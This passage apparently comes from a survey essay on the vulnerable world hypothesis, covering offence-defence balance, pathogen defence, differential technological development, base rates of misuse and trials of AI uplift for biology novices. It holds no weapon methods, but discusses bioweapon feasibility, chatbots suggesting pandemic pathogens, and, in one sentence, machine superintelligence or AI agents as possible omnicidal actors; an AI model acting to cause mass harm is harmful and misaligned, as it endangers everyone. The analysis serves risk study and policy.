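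A more serious weakness is that future inventions may not resemble past ones. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) discusses a similar argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes any ocean it touches. The argument is that if ice-nine could form easily, it would have formed by chance long ago and nobody would be here. Nielsen replies that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules. Someone who understood water well could search directly for the dangerous ones. New weapons usually come from this kind of search, so a long safe past is weak evidence about what people will find once they understand more.

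Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one hot enough spark would set the whole desert alight. These people would have a perfect safety record, and the danger would seem absurd to them until they learned enough chemistry to cause it. Real experts have made this kind of mistake, including Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said the atomic bomb "will never go off".

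The cost of energy doesn't make mass destruction expensive either. By Nielsen's estimate, the energy in a kilotonne of explosive yield would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, and one type of large American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne. Fissile material is the obstacle that keeps nuclear weapons scarce, and another weapon might not require anything so hard to get.

### Is mass destruction getting easier?

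If small groups were becoming steadily more dangerous, the trend should appear in data. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 2018 post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that people often claim such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but that he had yet to see a data series showing it for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

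Kelly's claim seems too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed 149 other people, although he needed a machine that thousands of people had built and a job that put him at the controls. Sandberg's result is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the view that the world is moving gradually towards easy nukes. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because a chart of the explosive power of bombs up to 1944 would have shown no sign of the Hiroshima bomb.

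Hanson also cites the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". He thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that call for more government against equally unlikely, extreme ones that call for less. This is a fair warning about using premise 1, but it gives no reason to think the premise is false.

### Other ways to read the urn

On the simplest reading of Bostrom's urn, each draw is random and unaffected by earlier ones. If the urn contains a black ball, people who keep drawing will eventually pull it out, and nothing they draw before it will protect them. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, points out that this conflicts with Bostrom's own view that a later invention can end a vulnerability. If that invention had come first, the vulnerability would never have existed. So a ball's colour depends on which balls have already been drawn.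 A new germ, for example, is much less dangerous in a world that already has cheap, effective vaccines and good protective equipment.

Tabarrok then assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, and that a world with all possible technologies would be safe. From this he argues for broader and faster progress. If people develop several technologies at once, a dangerous one and its antidote may arrive together. When the antidote comes later, faster progress shortens the wait.

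The argument for drawing many inventions at once is weak unless the urn holds very few. Suppose it holds 1,000 inventions in random order, including one danger and its one antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes first or in the same handful is still only about 50.5 per cent. With ten dangers, each needing its own antidote, the chance that all ten antidotes arrive in time is about one in a thousand. If a black ball destroyed civilisation at once, there would be little hope even under Tabarrok's own assumptions.

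Speed is a better argument, because a dangerous technology may take years to cause a disaster. If the risk is 2 per cent a year until the antidote arrives, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent over a twenty-year wait and 18 per cent over a ten-year wait. But faster discovery shortens the wait only if the antidote also reaches people faster, and safety trials, factories and building work would not automatically speed up along with research.

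Both readings treat the order of inventions as random. Bostrom drops this assumption when he discusses policy. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with elastic bands so that pulling one out brings others with it. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, takes the idea of clues much further. He wants researchers to find the black balls in the urn and leave them there. They would build a "tech tree", a chart of which inventions lead to which, as in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches. He compares this to the way a mechanic can repair a car with tens of thousands of parts by using a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković thinks technology must always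 be mappable in this way, because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, mostly from existing technologies. He also points to exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics would allow people to build long before anyone can build it. His paper also argues that repression breeds people who want to destroy the world.

One objection is that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted is probably only weakly connected to present knowledge. Ćirković answers with a list of experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. He admits that this doesn't show the problem can be solved, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too optimistic about mapping future technologies, since even Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist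 in 1933, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine".

A good map would also be dangerous. Nielsen compares some weapons to demons in folk tales that people can summon by saying their true names, because knowing that a weapon is possible may be most of what someone needs to build it. Attackers could use a public map of black balls to decide what to build, and a secret map would need guarding like any other weapons secret. Partial maps still seem worth having. Biologists don't need a complete tech tree to tell that work on making germs spread more easily is riskier than work on air filters.

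### Why pathogens are the main candidate

Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness helps to narrow the search. In his cases of "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people spend a year making either a small nuclear bomb or a germ. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take 24,000 bombs and 120,000 people working for a year, whereas five people would be enough with the germ. Reaching Bostrom's economic threshold might take fewer bombs.

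Germs, unlike bombs, make copies of themselves, and infected people spread them without meaning to, so an attacker doesn't have to bring them to every target. Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, notes that this makes delivery simpler, though an attacker still has to manage it. He also thinks biotechnology is harder to give up than other dangerous technologies, because everyone wants cures, and learning to cure genetic disease also teaches people how to cause it. In 2016, scientific advisers to the US president warned that technically competent individuals with access to modern laboratories might soon be able to use engineered microbes destructively.

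None of this shows that a germ able to devastate civilisation is possible, let alone that five semi-skilled people could make one. Sotos's own precedent is a laboratory-preserved organism that caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s and whose descendants circulated for some 30 years, and civilisation survived it easily. Nielsen adds that whether a given germ would be catastrophic depends not only on the laws of physics but also on accidents of history, such as which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. A germ that would be a black ball for one population might be a nuisance in another, so judging the premise requires looking at defence.

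### How the offence-defence balance works

The offence-defence balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The term comes from military studies, where it first referred to the difficulty of seizing territory. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers have since used it for costs, damage and stability, among other things. It also questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. But Premise 1 depends on the answer to a stricter version of that question. If one successful attack would be a catastrophe, it is not enough for defenders to win most of the time or to spend less than attackers.

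The balance can also shift as both sides spend more. It is usually measured as a ratio, for instance that an invader needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender's $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that $6 million might not then beat $2 million. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, invaders will go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. They mention France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. German forces exploited the gap in the Second World War.

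Their model of software shows the pattern with numbers. Let a program contain N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker has found is

A × (N − D)/N

The table gives the results when there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
| --- | --- |
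| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where extra troops first let the attacker mass at weak points and then let the defender fill the whole front. Their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar tools and find similar flaws, the defender does better than in the table.

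The model gives reason for optimism about ordinary computer security, but less about catastrophes. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still knows as many that the defender has missed as when each had found 10. Even when each has found 99, the attacker knows about one that the defender has missed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out more generally that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. The model also includes only one attacker, and many attackers searching separately may together find every flaw the defender has missed.

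In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that people could still find software flaws that automated tools could not. AI systems have since become far better at this work, which has much the same effect as attackers and defenders all putting in more effort. Whether that helps attackers or defenders depends partly on who they are. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that the firms willing to pay for the best defences also protect their customers to some extent. But many organisations run enough of their own software that they need to invest in defence separately. Defenders could therefore have the advantage at Google while attackers have it at a local water company.

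In this model, the defender can catch up only if the number of ways to attack is limited and the defender wins wherever both sides are equally prepared. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of drones may meet such conditions and that missiles probably don't. Pathogens seem to fail the first condition if each possible germ counts as a separate way to attack, because there are far too many to prepare for one by one. But people and buildings are limited in number, and clean air in every building or good masks for everybody would work against many different airborne germs. If defence against pathogens ever catches up, it will probably be through general protections like these.

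Several layers of protection can also make up for the weakness of each one. If each layer lets through one attack in ten, independently of the others, six layers let through one in a million, and three more would offset a thousandfold increase in the number of attacks. But if attackers became fast enough to get past each layer half the time, six layers would let through one attack in 64, and it would take twenty to get back to one in a million. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses computer defences in a similar way and finds that the chance of a breach is especially sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides. Defenders can slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions or by limiting the speed of data transfers, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders have fewer such options against a germ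 that is already spreading.

### When publishing helps the defender

A capability often becomes easier because someone publishes how to do it. In computer security, many people think publishing flaws is good on balance, because defenders learn about them and fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when this reasoning applies to other fields. They compare how much a publication helps attackers, beyond what they could have found out and used anyway, with how much it helps defenders. Publication helps defenders little if no good remedy exists or if the remedy is hard to spread.

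Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and computers download the fix automatically. Attackers would quite likely have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gains little. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

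Defending against a pathogen can be harder than fixing a lock. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and knowing about a threat in advance is of limited use if no treatment is possible. Knowledge of nuclear weapons helps defenders even less. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, as Shevlane and Dafoe remark.

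The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wide when a discovery is very hard to make but easy to apply, which is the kind of discovery premise 1 requires. Their framework also shows why one policy for all of science would be a mistake. For AI research, they tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. One reason is that AI can exploit social habits, which can't be fixed with a software patch. For example, criminals have already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice.

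### Would defence against pathogens always lag?

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defenders would catch up within a few years. The first is the number of possible attacks. If biology allows a million different ones, and each takes a year to counter, there could be some undefended attack for a million years. This assumes that scientists work on one defence at a time and that each defence stops only one attack. Ten thousand teams working in parallel would still need a century, which is a long time to be exposed, though broad defences such as clean air could shorten it a great deal.

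Sotos's most convincing reason is that inventing a remedy is only one step in stopping an attack. Unless people are already vaccinated, someone must detect the attack, identify the germ, and develop and test a remedy. Factories must then make perhaps billions of doses, and health workers must deliver them before the germ takes hold. Covid-19 shows roughly how long this takes. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first people outside trials received a fully tested vaccine that December. In the autumn of 2021, about half the world's people had still not had a dose. This was by far the fastest effort in history, but it would have been much too slow against a germ that spread as quickly and killed most of those it infected. Lockdowns and masks can provide more time, but only if the people who grow food and run power stations can keep working safely.

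He also suggests that some defences may be impossible in principle. All known living things adjust the activity of their genes to their surroundings. If a weapon exploited this ability, and the only defence was to remove it, the defence would kill the person it was meant to protect. Nobody has shown that such a weapon could exist. Even if it could, a germ would still have to get into the body, so a physical barrier might protect people even if no medicine could.

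Governments must also decide to use their defences in time, and attackers could interfere with that decision, for example by spreading confusion about whether an outbreak is real. Defences that are always on, such as air filters that run every day, avoid much of this problem because they work even if the government hasn't recognised an attack.

Given these replies, permanent helplessness against pathogens is unlikely, but a dangerous gap of years or decades is still possible. Someone also has to pay for much of the better defence and put it in place before an attack. In Sotos's model, readying defences lowers E, the number of actors able to end civilisation. If defences could contain a germ, even a million people who knew how to make it would be unable to end civilisation with it.

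There is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders now have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and says that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers whether leading AI developers could use their early access to each new capability to protect everyone else. This head start is worth less when defence is much harder than attack, and the paper warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one.

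### Can defence come first?

If defence can win eventually, the order of inventions matters a great deal. Bostrom proposes influencing that order by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Ideally each protection would arrive before the danger it counters, or else as soon as possible afterwards. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper and smaller enrichment plants would make bombs easier to build but electricity only slightly cheaper. He would speed up disease monitoring and air filtration.

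The policy can work even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because a delay of even a month could matter when a technology adds to the risk every month until defences are ready. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of time and money if it made no difference to when the discovery came.

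Tabarrok worries that governments would do this badly. If they banned laser enrichment, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey and North Korea would not, so the ban would mainly stop the harmless uses. Regulators may also misjudge a technology and hold up an antidote. These are good reasons to be wary of broad bans, but much weaker objections to funding vaccines and air filters, where a mistake wastes money without making anyone less safe.

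Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, relies mainly on this second half of the policy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in 2023 as a programme to invest heavily in defensive technologies. It appeals to people who fear both catastrophe and central control, since it might make dangerous capabilities survivable without anyone deciding who may hold them. According to Nielsen, however, neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make markets supply enough defence. For example, clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, including people who didn't pay for it, so companies will provide too little of it. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that impose risks on others.

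The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developing AI to counter threats from AI may also speed up offensive capabilities. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration as an answer to the open release of very capable AI models. They argue that some weapons, including biological ones, appear much easier to develop than to defend against. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.

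Bostrom identifies a limit to both policies. Protection may be much harder to develop than destruction, or destruction may keep the advantage even at technological maturity, when people can do nearly everything that is physically feasible. Reaching maturity sooner would not help in that case. Tabarrok assumes instead that every danger has an antidote and that the end state is safe. Neither has shown which view is true, and much of the disagreement about faster progress depends on the answer.

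Nuclear weapons suggest that offence can have a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that the United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to intercept incoming missiles, but failed to create a defence that missiles couldn't get through. Some eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Civilisation has survived because few states have the weapons and those states have reasons not to use them. A pathogen that had the same lasting advantage and didn't require rare materials would fully satisfy premise 1.

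### Fragile systems

Some of Sotos's scenarios don't require an exceptionally deadly weapon. He points out that a densely populated world depends on critical infrastructure and tightly optimised industry, and that disrupting these might cause enough chaos to end technical civilisation. A technology can be less destructive and still count as a decisive capability if these systems are easier to break.

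David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis (2020) goes further because it does not require an attacker. Manheim suggests that as societies become more complex and interdependent, they may inevitably become so fragile that an ordinary failure could spread through the whole system and cause collapse. In August 2003, overgrown trees touched power lines in Ohio while a software fault kept an alarm from sounding, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Engineers restored most of it within days with help from regions that still had power, but a worldwide failure would leave no such regions.

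That blackout did not come close to ending civilisation, and complexity also has advantages. A country whose harvest fails can buy food from abroad, which a medieval village could not. We do not know whether fragility grows faster than the ability to recover. If it does, keeping dangerous technology away from people would not be enough. Societies would also need stockpiles, spare capacity and ways to stop one failure from causing the next. Ordinary regulators could require most of these without controlling who has which technologies.

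## How many people would use it?

If a technology meets premise 1, the danger depends on what its holders would do with it. Premise 3 is that some of them would misuse it, on purpose or by mistake. This is hard to deny if there are enough holders, so people mainly disagree about how many would misuse it. Discussions often fail to distinguish how many people want mass destruction, how many of those people could carry it out, and how many disasters would happen by accident.

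### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that "more than one person in a million" belongs to an apocalyptic residual, people who would each destroy a city and whom no punishment would deter. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Some of them would presumably stop short of destroying everything. The figure is also a share of the population, not a yearly chance of misuse. All 8,000 might act within a month of getting the weapon, or a handful might act each year.

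His argument for the number is general rather than statistical. He lists motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, and says that human character is so varied that for almost any immoral or self-defeating act, somebody will choose it. This is a good reason to think the share is above zero, but it doesn't help us decide between one in a million and one in a hundred million, or about 8,000 people worldwide and about 80.

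How much the exact share of willing users matters depends on who has access. Suppose that only the 180,000 or so people who have published at least five papers on genetic techniques could make the weapon. If one person in a million is willing to use it, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of willing users in this group is 0.18, and there is an 84 per cent chance that there are none. If everyone alive could make the weapon and one success would be enough, the share would have to be below about one in 78 billion for a 90 per cent chance that nobody was willing. Only about 117 billion people have ever been born, so even a complete record of human behaviour could barely show that the share is that low.

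### Who would want to?

Most people who use political violence have goals that require humanity to survive. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by wrecking global society, and that a rational North Korean government would avoid a nuclear war that might ruin its own harvests. The terrorism researcher Zachary Kallenborn similarly says in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that most terrorists have constituencies and goals.

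Torres looks among four kinds of people for "omnicidal agents", who might want to kill everyone. Some religious believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some future ecoterrorists might see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about minimising suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this seems to require painlessly destroying humanity. Finally, some killers with private motives, such as school shooters, want to kill as many people as they can before they die. Torres also lists machine superintelligence, and a count today may have to include AI agents.

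Few people who hold such views act on them. In May 2025, one man who believed that nobody should be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed only himself.

The weapon also affects who would want to use it. Torres suggests that a negative utilitarian would avoid anything likely to leave survivors, since a partial catastrophe would add to suffering. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who posted bombs to scientists and businessmen, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out, so someone like him might choose a pathogen that killed only part of the population. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres later sorted dangerous agents by their goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Any of these could pass Bostrom's threshold for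 devastation, so his hypothesis covers more people than those who want everyone dead.

### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo is probably the closest any organisation has come to combining apocalyptic aims with serious scientific resources. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a final war, and it had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it sprayed what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a strain that vets use as a vaccine. It had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* notes that Aum's ambitions often exceeded its abilities, and that it even looked for a device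 to cause earthquakes.

Aum shows that one group can have motive, money and training, but in the 1990s these weren't enough to make its biological weapons work. It failed for technical reasons, so its failure gives little reason to expect a similar group to fail with a technology that is easy to use. But the subway attack seems to have been an attempt to disrupt an expected police raid, which is a fairly ordinary motive. We don't know whether Aum's members would have gone through with killing most of humanity.

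Al-Qaeda is weaker evidence for an apocalyptic residual. It recruited scientists to work on anthrax in Afghanistan until the American invasion of 2001 interrupted them, and it was clearly willing to kill thousands of civilians. But it wanted to drive the United States out of Muslim countries and change how those countries were governed. Anthrax suits these limited aims because it does not spread easily from person to person. A contagious germ would have killed al-Qaeda's own supporters. Al-Qaeda is better evidence about easy nukes, because an attacker can choose which city to bomb, and hundreds of attackers with limited aims could together bring down civilisation.

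Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reach a similar view of the overall record. Several violent groups have shown an interest in threatening humanity's existence, but have fallen far short of being able to do it. Terrorists could attack humanity directly, sabotage the defences against some other catastrophe, or do damage that makes one more likely. The two indirect routes might need less skill, but they would work only if another danger was already present.

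### What the base rates show

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. About half of them killed nobody. The deadliest, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths is about 400,000 times that number. But the database doesn't show why most attacks kill so few people, since some attackers want only a few deaths and others would have killed more with a better weapon.

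Cases where many people already have the means are more informative. In the United States almost any adult can get a gun, and in recent years about six people a year have killed four or more victims in a public shooting. Among some 260 million adults, that is roughly one in 40 million per year, or about one in 800,000 over fifty years of adult life. This is close to Bostrom's figure, but the match is partly a coincidence because the rate depends on the minimum number of victims chosen.

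Airline pilots have a far more destructive capability. Since 1980, they have deliberately crashed airliners with passengers aboard perhaps seven times, counting some disputed cases such as EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999. Assuming about 200,000 airline pilots were working at any one time, that is roughly one crash per year per million pilots. This rate is much higher than the rate for mass shootings, even though airlines select pilots carefully and doctors examine them regularly.

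If a million people held a capability that could end civilisation with one use, the formula relating misuse rate to survival would give a median time to disaster of about eight months at the pilots' rate and 28 years at the shooters' rate. Neither figure is a forecast, because people might use this capability at a different rate. Most of the pilots seem to have been suicidal, with little interest in the passengers. A pilot can also crash in minutes without preparation, whereas someone who needed months to make a germ would have time to recover from a crisis or be found out. Mass shooters often want fame, which requires other people to survive, and many people who would kill strangers would not want to kill their own children.

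The rates might also be too low. A shooter has to face the victims, while someone releasing a germ could do it unnoticed and be far away when people began to die. Given the pilots' record, we also shouldn't assume that skilled people with good jobs are safe. These cases make it hard to believe that the misuse rate among ordinary people would be anywhere near one in a thousand per year, but they don't show whether it would be closer to one in a million or one in a billion.

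### Motive and competence

Sceptics point out that very few people want a global catastrophe. Most violence has a limited aim, such as money, territory, revenge or a change of government, and governments can sometimes bargain with or deter people who have such aims. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and tend to be isolated. They find it hard to raise money or recruit skilled helpers, since most experts would be horrified by the plan.

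The risk depends on how many people have both the motive and the ability. Suppose that 8,000 people want to destroy civilisation, that one in a thousand of them could learn to do it, and that one in ten of those would persist through months of secret work. The expected number of successful attackers is then 0.8. These fractions are invented, but they show how quickly the number shrinks with each requirement. Making a weapon takes patience, money and a tolerance for repeated failure, and the delusions or rage that might motivate an attacker can make all three harder to sustain.

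A sceptic can also point out that people have long been able to do much more damage than they usually do, for example by poisoning food or attacking power lines. If terrible attacks remain rare, either they are harder than they look, the people who want to carry them out are less capable than we fear, or existing police work is better than it seems. Each of these explanations would weaken the case for drastic measures.

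The first reply is that the rarity of willing attackers gives little protection in a large population. The 0.8 successful attackers in the example already give a 55 per cent chance of at least one success, and new people grow up or fall into despair every year. The second reply is that imitation can quickly raise the share of willing people. Lorries had been common for most of a century when, in July 2016, a man drove one into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within sixteen months, attackers had used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. Such attacks had been rare before partly because few people had thought of them. Imitation matters less for a weapon that destroys civilisation on its first use, though failed or partial attacks could still inspire others.

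The same person sometimes has both the motive and the skill for an attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a leading expert committed the worst biological attack in American history. But the attack was small, and the letters told recipients to take penicillin, so it is poor evidence that experts want to kill large numbers of people.

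The strongest reply is that better tools could make competence unnecessary. If people no longer needed training or helpers, the sceptic's one in a thousand might become one in ten, and the expected number of successful attackers would rise from 0.8 to 80. Whether tools are having this effect is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it with AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

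*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI models help beginners with real laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

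The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with AI models (5.2 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without), and they got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

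The null result is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants could also have used the models better. Forty per cent of those who had them never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

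A November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, traced much of the failure to bad advice. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor laboratory skills were the main problem. But many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method, so up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate as high. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several important mistakes and gave better answers to badly written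 questions.

Beginners gain much more from models when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve some of them. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better still without the novices. If laboratory work becomes more automated, results like these will be a better guide to what a novice can do in practice.

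People still disagree about how much practical skill a dangerous project needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks or months. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues accept that this is a real barrier but doubt that every dangerous project would run into it.

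The trial offers some support for their view. Nine of the 153 beginners, or about one in 17, finished the core tasks in eight weeks. If the same share of Bostrom's 8,000 could do as well, that would be nearly 500 people. The number able to carry out an attack would be far lower, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the steps separately and in the open. But lack of training doesn't seem to filter out everyone, so the sceptic's argument depends on the other filters stopping the rest.

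*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that 77 forecasters and biology experts had expected the models to help much more than they did. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent before they saw the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. "Large" meant at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, far below Bostrom's threshold. They said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently saw skill as only one of the obstacles, and their estimate included laboratory accidents, which helping novices might barely affect.

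A researcher on the trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), called the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and noted that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The trial also tested only novices. A model that saves a trained biologist a year of work might matter more than one that helps a beginner with basic lab techniques, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

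### Cyberattacks as a contrast

Misuse of computers is common. The FBI received more than 850,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, mostly about fraud, with reported losses of over $16 billion. Millions of people have the means to commit these crimes, which are profitable, and the police rarely catch offenders in other countries. Yet no cyberattack has come close to devastating civilisation.

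The high rate of misuse would not carry over to a civilisation-ending weapon, because most cybercriminals need their victims to survive and pay. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. DarkSide then said that it only wanted money and would check its partners' targets more carefully in future. An extortionist with a doomsday weapon would have a similar reason not to use it, but might still end up doing so if a threat went wrong.

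Attackers with limited aims can also do far more damage than they intend. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. A germ could spread beyond its target in the same way. Counting only people who want to destroy civilisation would miss those who want to hurt one country but misjudge how far their weapon will spread.

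### Judging the likelihood of malicious use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for judging whether people will use an AI system for a harmful purpose. The first is plausibility, or whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. The second is performance, or how well, cheaply and reliably it does so compared with other tools. The third is observed use, or whether people actually use it that way.

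The stages can lead to different conclusions. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them, which alarmed policymakers. The exercise showed plausibility, but it did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so it could not show that they made an attacker more capable. The laboratory trial made that comparison, so it belongs to the performance stage.

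At the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry ask what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it. Predictions about this have often been wrong. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Analysts also tend to assume that an enemy would act as the analysts would, and people who regularly imagine catastrophes may overestimate how many others want one to happen.

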